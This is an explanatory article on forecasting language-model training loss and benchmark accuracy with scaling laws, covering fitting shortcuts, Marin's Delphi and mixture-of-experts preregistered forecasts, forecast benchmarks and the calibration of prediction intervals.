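The fit uses the lowest loss in each row. The simplest formula is the one ArchSpace uses for its five-point fits, L = E + K/C^c, where K and c are fitted constants. Under this formula, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the part of the loss above E by the same factor. The best losses fall by 0.48 and then by 0.32, so the factor is two-thirds. The next two drops should be 0.21 and 0.14, which gives a loss of 2.43 at 10²¹ FLOPs and 2.28 at 10²². All the drops after the two measured ones add up to 0.64, so E is 2.00.

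The best model size also grows by a factor of about 3.2 for each tenfold increase in compute. The plan for 10²¹ FLOPs is therefore a model of about 2.9B parameters trained on 57 billion tokens.

Small errors in the measured losses grow in the forecast. If the loss at 10²⁰ FLOPs had been 2.61 instead of 2.64, an error of about 1%, the forecast for 10²² would fall from 2.28 to 2.17, an error of 5%. The choice of formula matters as much. Leaving out E and drawing a straight line on logarithmic axes through the last two points gives 2.10. Real fits use more budgets, which reduces the effect of a single bad run but not the effect of a wrong formula.

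Researchers can also fit the five constants of Hoffmann's formula to all the runs at once, but many prefer a shortcut. At each budget they fit a parabola to the loss against the logarithm of model size, take its lowest point as the best size, and then draw a line through the best sizes. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this shortcut gives the wrong answer even on data without noise, because a parabola is symmetric and the true curve is symmetric only if the exponents for size and tokens are equal. With Hoffmann's published exponents and sizes from a sixteenth to sixteen times the best one, the estimates were about 4% off at every budget. With sizes from half to twice the best one, the error was 0.3%.

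The error can be much larger in real experiments. When Czech's group applied the shortcut to Meta's published Llama 3 runs, the shortcut overestimated the best number of tokens by about 60% at the scale of the 405B model, which would waste 6.5% of the training compute, or about $1.4 million. Much of the error came from budgets at which Meta's model sizes were not centred on the best one. Once Czech's group removed those budgets and the ones with nearly flat curves, the shortcut and the full fit agreed.

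They also made the full fit easier. For any given pair of exponents, a simple regression gives the other three constants, so the program searches over only two numbers instead of five.

These curves are so flat near their lowest point that a 60% error in tokens wastes only 6.5% of the compute. In the invented table, doubling the model size raises the loss by at most 0.04. Because the curves are flat, a forecast of the loss can be accurate even when the estimate of the best model size is poor.

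### Gadre's 104 models

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, tested how far such a curve reaches. They trained 104 models with 11M to 6.9B parameters on three datasets: C4, RefinedWeb, and RedPajama, an open mixture of web text and other sources. The ratio of tokens to parameters, M, ranged from 5 to 640, so their formula had to cover overtrained models as well:

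L = E + (aM^η + bM^−η) / C^η.

At fixed compute, a larger M means a smaller model trained on more tokens. The smaller model raises the first term in the bracket, and the extra tokens lower the second. Because the exponent η does not depend on M, overtraining shifts the loss curve without changing how fast the loss above E falls.

They fitted the four constants to five runs, the largest with 411M parameters. The fit predicted, to within 0.7%, the loss of a 1.4B model trained on 900 billion tokens of RedPajama, a run that used about 300 times the compute of the five combined. It was equally accurate for a 6.9B model trained on 138 billion tokens. The first model had 640 tokens per parameter and the second had 20, so the formula extrapolated in both directions.

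The 300-fold figure makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Before choosing the five runs, Gadre and colleagues had trained 435 small models to find good settings. They had also dropped a group of small models whose losses were below the trend, because they seemed to have benefited from taking more training steps than their neighbours. That explanation is reasonable, but they published the fit and the large runs together, so readers can't tell whether they would have made the same choices without knowing the large runs' results.

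Benchmarks were harder to predict. Gadre's group related the average error on 17 tasks to the loss with an exponential curve, and forecast the 6.9B model's average error almost exactly. The fit had to include a 1.4B run, so the target had only 20 times the compute of the fitted runs. Without that run, the forecast missed by 10.6%. Forecasts for single tasks were poor even with it. The predicted error on HellaSwag was off by 26% for the RedPajama model and by about 80% for the models trained on the other two datasets. The fits also often failed to predict the loss on code for models trained on C4, which contains little code.

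### Delphi's rules for building a model

Marin released Delphi in May 2026 as an open suite designed for forecasting. It consists of rules that turn a compute budget into a model, the models trained with those rules, and a scaling law fitted to the smaller models. The budgets run from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs.

Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens* documents one of the models these rules produce, which has 6.7B parameters and trained on only 7 billion tokens, about one token per parameter. That split would be a poor choice for a model meant to be used, but the grid includes it because locating the fit's lowest point at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs requires some models that are too large for their token counts.

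The design follows Alibaba's Qwen3, with 33 layers, a width of 3,328, one attention head for every 128 units of width, and feed-forward blocks four times as wide as the model. The learning rate follows a warmup-stable-decay schedule, with a warmup of 10% and a cooldown of 20%. The data are a fixed mixture of Nemotron-CC, code and mathematical text.

Most of the work on such a recipe goes into the settings that have to change with scale. If a setting suits small models but gets steadily worse for larger ones, the large run's loss will finish above the curve and the forecast will be too optimistic. Poor settings for small models also make the forecast too optimistic, because they make the curve too steep.

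Delphi's optimizer removes one of those settings. Weight matrices normally grow during training, so a step of a given size changes them less and less. Weight decay counteracts the growth, and the best amount of decay depends on the optimizer and the width of the model, as Qiu and colleagues found for Muon. Hyperball fixes the length of each matrix instead, where length means the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Wen, Dang and colleagues, who designed it, give the update as

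W_new = R × Norm(W − ηR × Norm(u)).

Here u is the step that the underlying optimizer proposes, Norm rescales a matrix to length 1, R is the length the matrix should keep, and η is the learning rate. The rule takes a step of length ηR, then rescales the result to length R. A learning rate of 0.006 therefore moves a matrix by 0.6% of its length, regardless of the matrix's size or how long training has lasted. Because the length is fixed, weight decay is no longer needed, and the recipe omits it. Hyperball can wrap either Adam or Muon. Delphi uses the Adam version, called AdamH, and Marin's 535B model mostly uses the Muon version.

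The learning rate still has to fall as the token budget grows. *Scaling Optimal LR Across Token Horizons*, a 2025 conference paper, measured this effect and found that the best rate for a long run can be estimated from shorter ones. Delphi multiplies its reference rate by (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the token budget and T₀ is 2.5 billion tokens, so a budget ten times larger halves the rate. The factor is 0.74 for the 6.7B model and 0.19 for the longest run, which used 600 billion tokens. A separate rule adjusts the rate for the shape of the model and the batch size.

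### The forecast for the 25B model

Marin left the budgets of 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ FLOPs out of the fit and trained models at those budgets with several seeds. Before the largest run, a 25B model trained on 600 billion tokens, the team published a forecast of its final loss. The actual loss was within 0.2% of the forecast, which took about 1/300 of the run's compute.

An error in predicted loss, like a gap in loss between recipes, corresponds to a larger percentage difference in compute. If loss falls as compute to the power 0.05, an error of 0.2% is equivalent to a 4% difference in compute, an error of 0.7%, which Gadre's group had, to about 15%, and an error of 1% to about 22%. At a power of 0.1, these differences are about half as large. Delphi's forecast was very good by this measure too.

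It also depended on the small runs being large enough. The interactive page *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* covers a later stage, in which researchers trained Delphi models further on mathematics. Readers can remove the largest runs from the fit and see the forecasts for 10²¹ and 10²² FLOPs get worse, until the fit breaks down.

Marin designed Delphi's rules for compute-optimal runs, so the 0.2% result does not extend to overtrained models such as Olmicro's.

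### Forecasting benchmarks through soft metrics

Accuracy is a poor quantity to extrapolate because it can stay near chance while the model is improving. Suppose a task requires 50 correct tokens in a row. A model that gets each token right 90% of the time solves the task 0.5% of the time. At 95% per token it succeeds 8% of the time, and at 98% it succeeds 36% of the time. The scores of the smallest models alone would have no trend to fit, even though the probability of getting each token right had been rising.

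Delphi therefore forecasts benchmark accuracy in two steps. First, the scaling law predicts a soft metric from training compute. For multiple-choice tasks this is the log-probability the model gives each answer, and for tasks such as writing code it is the number of bits per byte the model needs to predict a correct solution. An S-shaped curve then converts the soft metric to accuracy. Marin used this method for MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K. According to its documentation, accuracy on such tasks stays near chance below about 10²¹ FLOPs, a range that includes all the budgets used in the fit.

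Marin fits the S-shaped curve to models from outside the suite, because the small Delphi models can't be used to find where accuracy starts to rise. Unlike the loss forecast, this assumes that models that give the right answers the same probability will also score the same. They can score differently if, for example, only one has learned to use lettered options. If the outside models saw more exam-like text than Delphi did, the curve will overestimate Delphi's accuracy. Bhagia's group avoided this problem by fitting both curves to OLMo's own ladder.

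### Marin's mixture-of-experts forecasts

Marin later registered forecasts for mixture-of-experts models, starting with the 129B model. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, gives the registered loss as 2.252. The site that republished this post reported that the final loss was lower than forecast, and Hall put the difference within 1%, so the final loss was between 2.23 and 2.25.

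A lower loss than expected is still a forecasting error, even though it benefits the model's users. If the final loss was at the low end of that range, the error was equivalent to 10% to 20% of the compute.

The next forecast was for the 67B model, called Snowball, which has only 2B active parameters. Dial reports that it also finished within 1% of its target. The two runs used similar compute, but the 129B model had about 60 tokens per active parameter and Snowball had about 5,000. Accurate forecasts at two such different ratios are better evidence for the forecasting method than two at the same ratio. The two models' losses can't be compared directly, because Snowball's data contained more code, which is easier to predict than ordinary text.

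For the 535B model, the team trained a ladder of four models with 1.6B to 27.7B parameters. Huxiu's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026) reports that the ladder used about 1% of the final run's compute and helped find faults as well as fit the curve.

Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) explains that the team registered the forecast on the project's GitHub page as a score on Paloma, based on runs 300 times smaller. The team expected pretraining to end on 1 December, but the run finished on 5 November. A fixed set of texts such as Paloma was a sensible choice, because the training loss shifts whenever the data mixture changes.

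The mixture changed during the run, and so did the sequence length, which according to Dial rose from 4,000 tokens to 16,000 and then to 65,000. Either change could move the final loss away from a forecast made for the original plan. Open Athena had allowed for this by calling the forecast a lower bound on performance, since the team planned to keep improving the model during the run.

That makes this forecast a weaker test than Delphi's. A final loss above the forecast would count against the scaling law, but one below it could mean that the improvements worked, that the law was too pessimistic, or both. Telling these apart would take a new forecast for the recipe the team ended up using. Hall's report that the loss was following the predictions comes from the first weeks of a run of about eleven weeks, so it is evidence mainly about that early period.

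### What registering a forecast rules out

The invented example shows why it matters to publish a forecast before the run. The same three losses gave a forecast of 2.28 at 10²² FLOPs with E in the formula and 2.10 without it. A researcher who already knew that the run had finished at 2.10 could choose the second formula, justify it plausibly, and report a perfect prediction. They could also drop a small run that spoiled the fit, or switch to another validation text where the forecast was closer. Each of these choices can look reasonable by itself, so a researcher could make them honestly.

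Registering a forecast fixes the predicted number before anyone knows the result, so later choices can't improve it. Registration also keeps failed forecasts on the record. If a team publishes only the forecasts that worked, readers can't tell a reliable method from a lucky one.

The team can still influence the result, though, by changing the data, the schedule or the stopping point during the run, or by choosing recipes that are easy to forecast. Dial says that Marin chose such recipes. He writes that a registered forecast is meaningful only if the team launches an architecture it trusts to scale predictably.

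That policy limits what we can conclude from the successes. In Marin's older 32B run, Hall recalls, the team more or less guessed the settings, the loss then spiked, and the model needed major changes during training, including the addition of QK-Norm. Small stable runs would not have predicted these problems. Marin's record since Delphi is therefore evidence about recipes tuned to scale smoothly.

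### Comparing forecasting methods

*ScAn-Bench (2026)*, from researchers in Freiburg and Jülich, tests the forecasting methods themselves. Each method needs different small runs, and training a new set for every method would take far too much compute. The researchers instead trained over 1,000 language models with 16M to 1B parameters, and a similar number of CLIP models. They then fitted a predictor that estimates the loss of any other configuration. Estimating the losses of a hundred language-model runs takes 17 seconds with the predictor, while training the models would take about 3,500 GPU-hours.

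Each method could use runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs and had to predict the best loss at 20 times that compute. For CLIP, the limits were about 500 times lower. The researchers compared four ways of choosing the small runs:

- fixing the model size and varying the tokens
- fixing the compute and varying the split
- choosing at random
- CARBS, a search that uses earlier results to decide what to try next

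They combined each of these with two formulas, Hoffmann's and a plain power law like the one Kaplan's group used, and repeated everything with ten seeds.

No combination of formula and method for choosing runs was best in every case. Hoffmann's formula usually predicted the loss more accurately than the plain power law. But when CARBS chose the runs, the power law was more accurate for language models, while Hoffmann's formula was much better for CLIP. CARBS found good configurations quickly, as intended, but it kept testing near them, so its data covered too narrow a range to show the best model size.

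The formula that predicted the loss best often gave the wrong model size. The recommended size depends on the exponents in Hoffmann's formula, which are as unstable here as Volkova and colleagues found them to be for optimizers. A power law fitted directly to the best sizes worked better, provided the runs were designed to find the best size at each budget.

These results probably understate the precision of a careful forecast like Delphi's. The predictor has a typical error of 0.27 on held-out language-model runs. If that is in units of loss, it is several times the gap between the two ArchSpace baselines. The researchers also left each method's own settings untuned, and 2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs is a small target. Even so, a method that succeeded for one type of model often failed for the other, which is a reason to doubt any forecasting recipe that its makers have tested on only one training pipeline.

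### Intervals that are too narrow

A forecast normally comes with an interval that should contain the result 95% of the time. *Conformalized Scaling Laws* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi) simulated runs resembling the Pythia suite, fitted a scaling law by ordinary regression, and checked its 95% intervals at scales beyond the fitted range. The intervals contained the true losses only 61% of the time.

The usual way of calculating the interval assumes that the formula is correct and that the only error is random scatter around it. Within the fitted range, a slightly wrong formula does little harm because the data constrain it. Beyond that range, the formula's error keeps growing, and the interval doesn't account for it.

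The strictness of the test may explain part of the shortfall. The 61% is a joint figure, and if that means the intervals at several scales all had to be right at once, five independent 95% intervals would all be right only 77% of the time. But 61% is still below 77%, and predictions at neighbouring scales tend to be wrong together, which should raise the joint figure.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's remedy is to base the interval on a law's measured errors. They set some runs aside, fit the law to the others, and measure how far off its predictions are for the runs they set aside. With 19 such runs, for instance, the 18th smallest error is the half-width of a 90% interval. The resulting intervals contained the true value 89.7% of the time, against a target of 90%, but they were wider.

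This method needs enough runs to set some aside, and the prediction errors on those runs have to resemble the error on the large run. The designer of a simulation can arrange this. But a real 10²³-FLOP run may go wrong in ways that no 10²⁰-FLOP run does, and an interval based on small runs would then be too narrow again. Very few developers have enough large runs to check for this.

### Why an accurate forecast doesn't rank two recipes

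A forecast for one recipe tests whether its loss curve continues as expected, but ranking two recipes depends on the difference between their curves, which is usually much smaller than either loss. Suppose recipe A would finish at a loss of 2.00 and recipe B at 2.02. A formula that ignored the recipe and predicted 2.01 for both would be accurate to within 0.5% each time but would not show which recipe was better.

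How well real forecasts would do depends on the size of their errors relative to the gap. This table assumes that each forecast's error is random and independent of the other's, and gives the chance that the better recipe also has the lower forecast:

| Typical error of each forecast | Gap of 0.4% | Gap of 1% | Gap of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 92% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 0.5% | 71% | 92% | Over 99% |
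| 1% | 61% | 76% | 92% |

Muon leads AdamW by about 0.4% in loss on Wen's 520M models at 160 tokens per parameter, and the two ArchSpace baselines differ by 1.2% at 10²⁰ FLOPs. Forecasts as accurate as Delphi's would usually rank both pairs correctly. Forecasts that are off by 1%, as Marin reported for its mixture-of-experts runs, would often misrank Muon and AdamW. They would still be accurate enough to detect large gains, such as Marin's theoretical 6.7-fold speedup over Delphi, which is equivalent to a loss reduction of roughly 10%.

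The errors in the two forecasts may not be independent, which could help or hurt the comparison. If two recipes share a dataset and most of their design, both forecasts will probably be wrong in the same direction, and much of the error cancels when they are compared. If the recipes respond differently to scale, the forecasts can be wrong in opposite directions, as they were for the largest ArchSpace runs. Errors of unequal size can also distort the comparison, which is why MaMMUT's real lead over CLIP was less than half the predicted one.

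DataDecide, which could check rankings directly, found that none of eight scaling-law methods beat ranking datasets by their scores at one small size. Marin's forecasts don't contradict this, because each was for a recipe the team had already chosen. Someone comparing that recipe with a new one would have to fit the new recipe's curve just as carefully, including its rules for learning rate and batch size.
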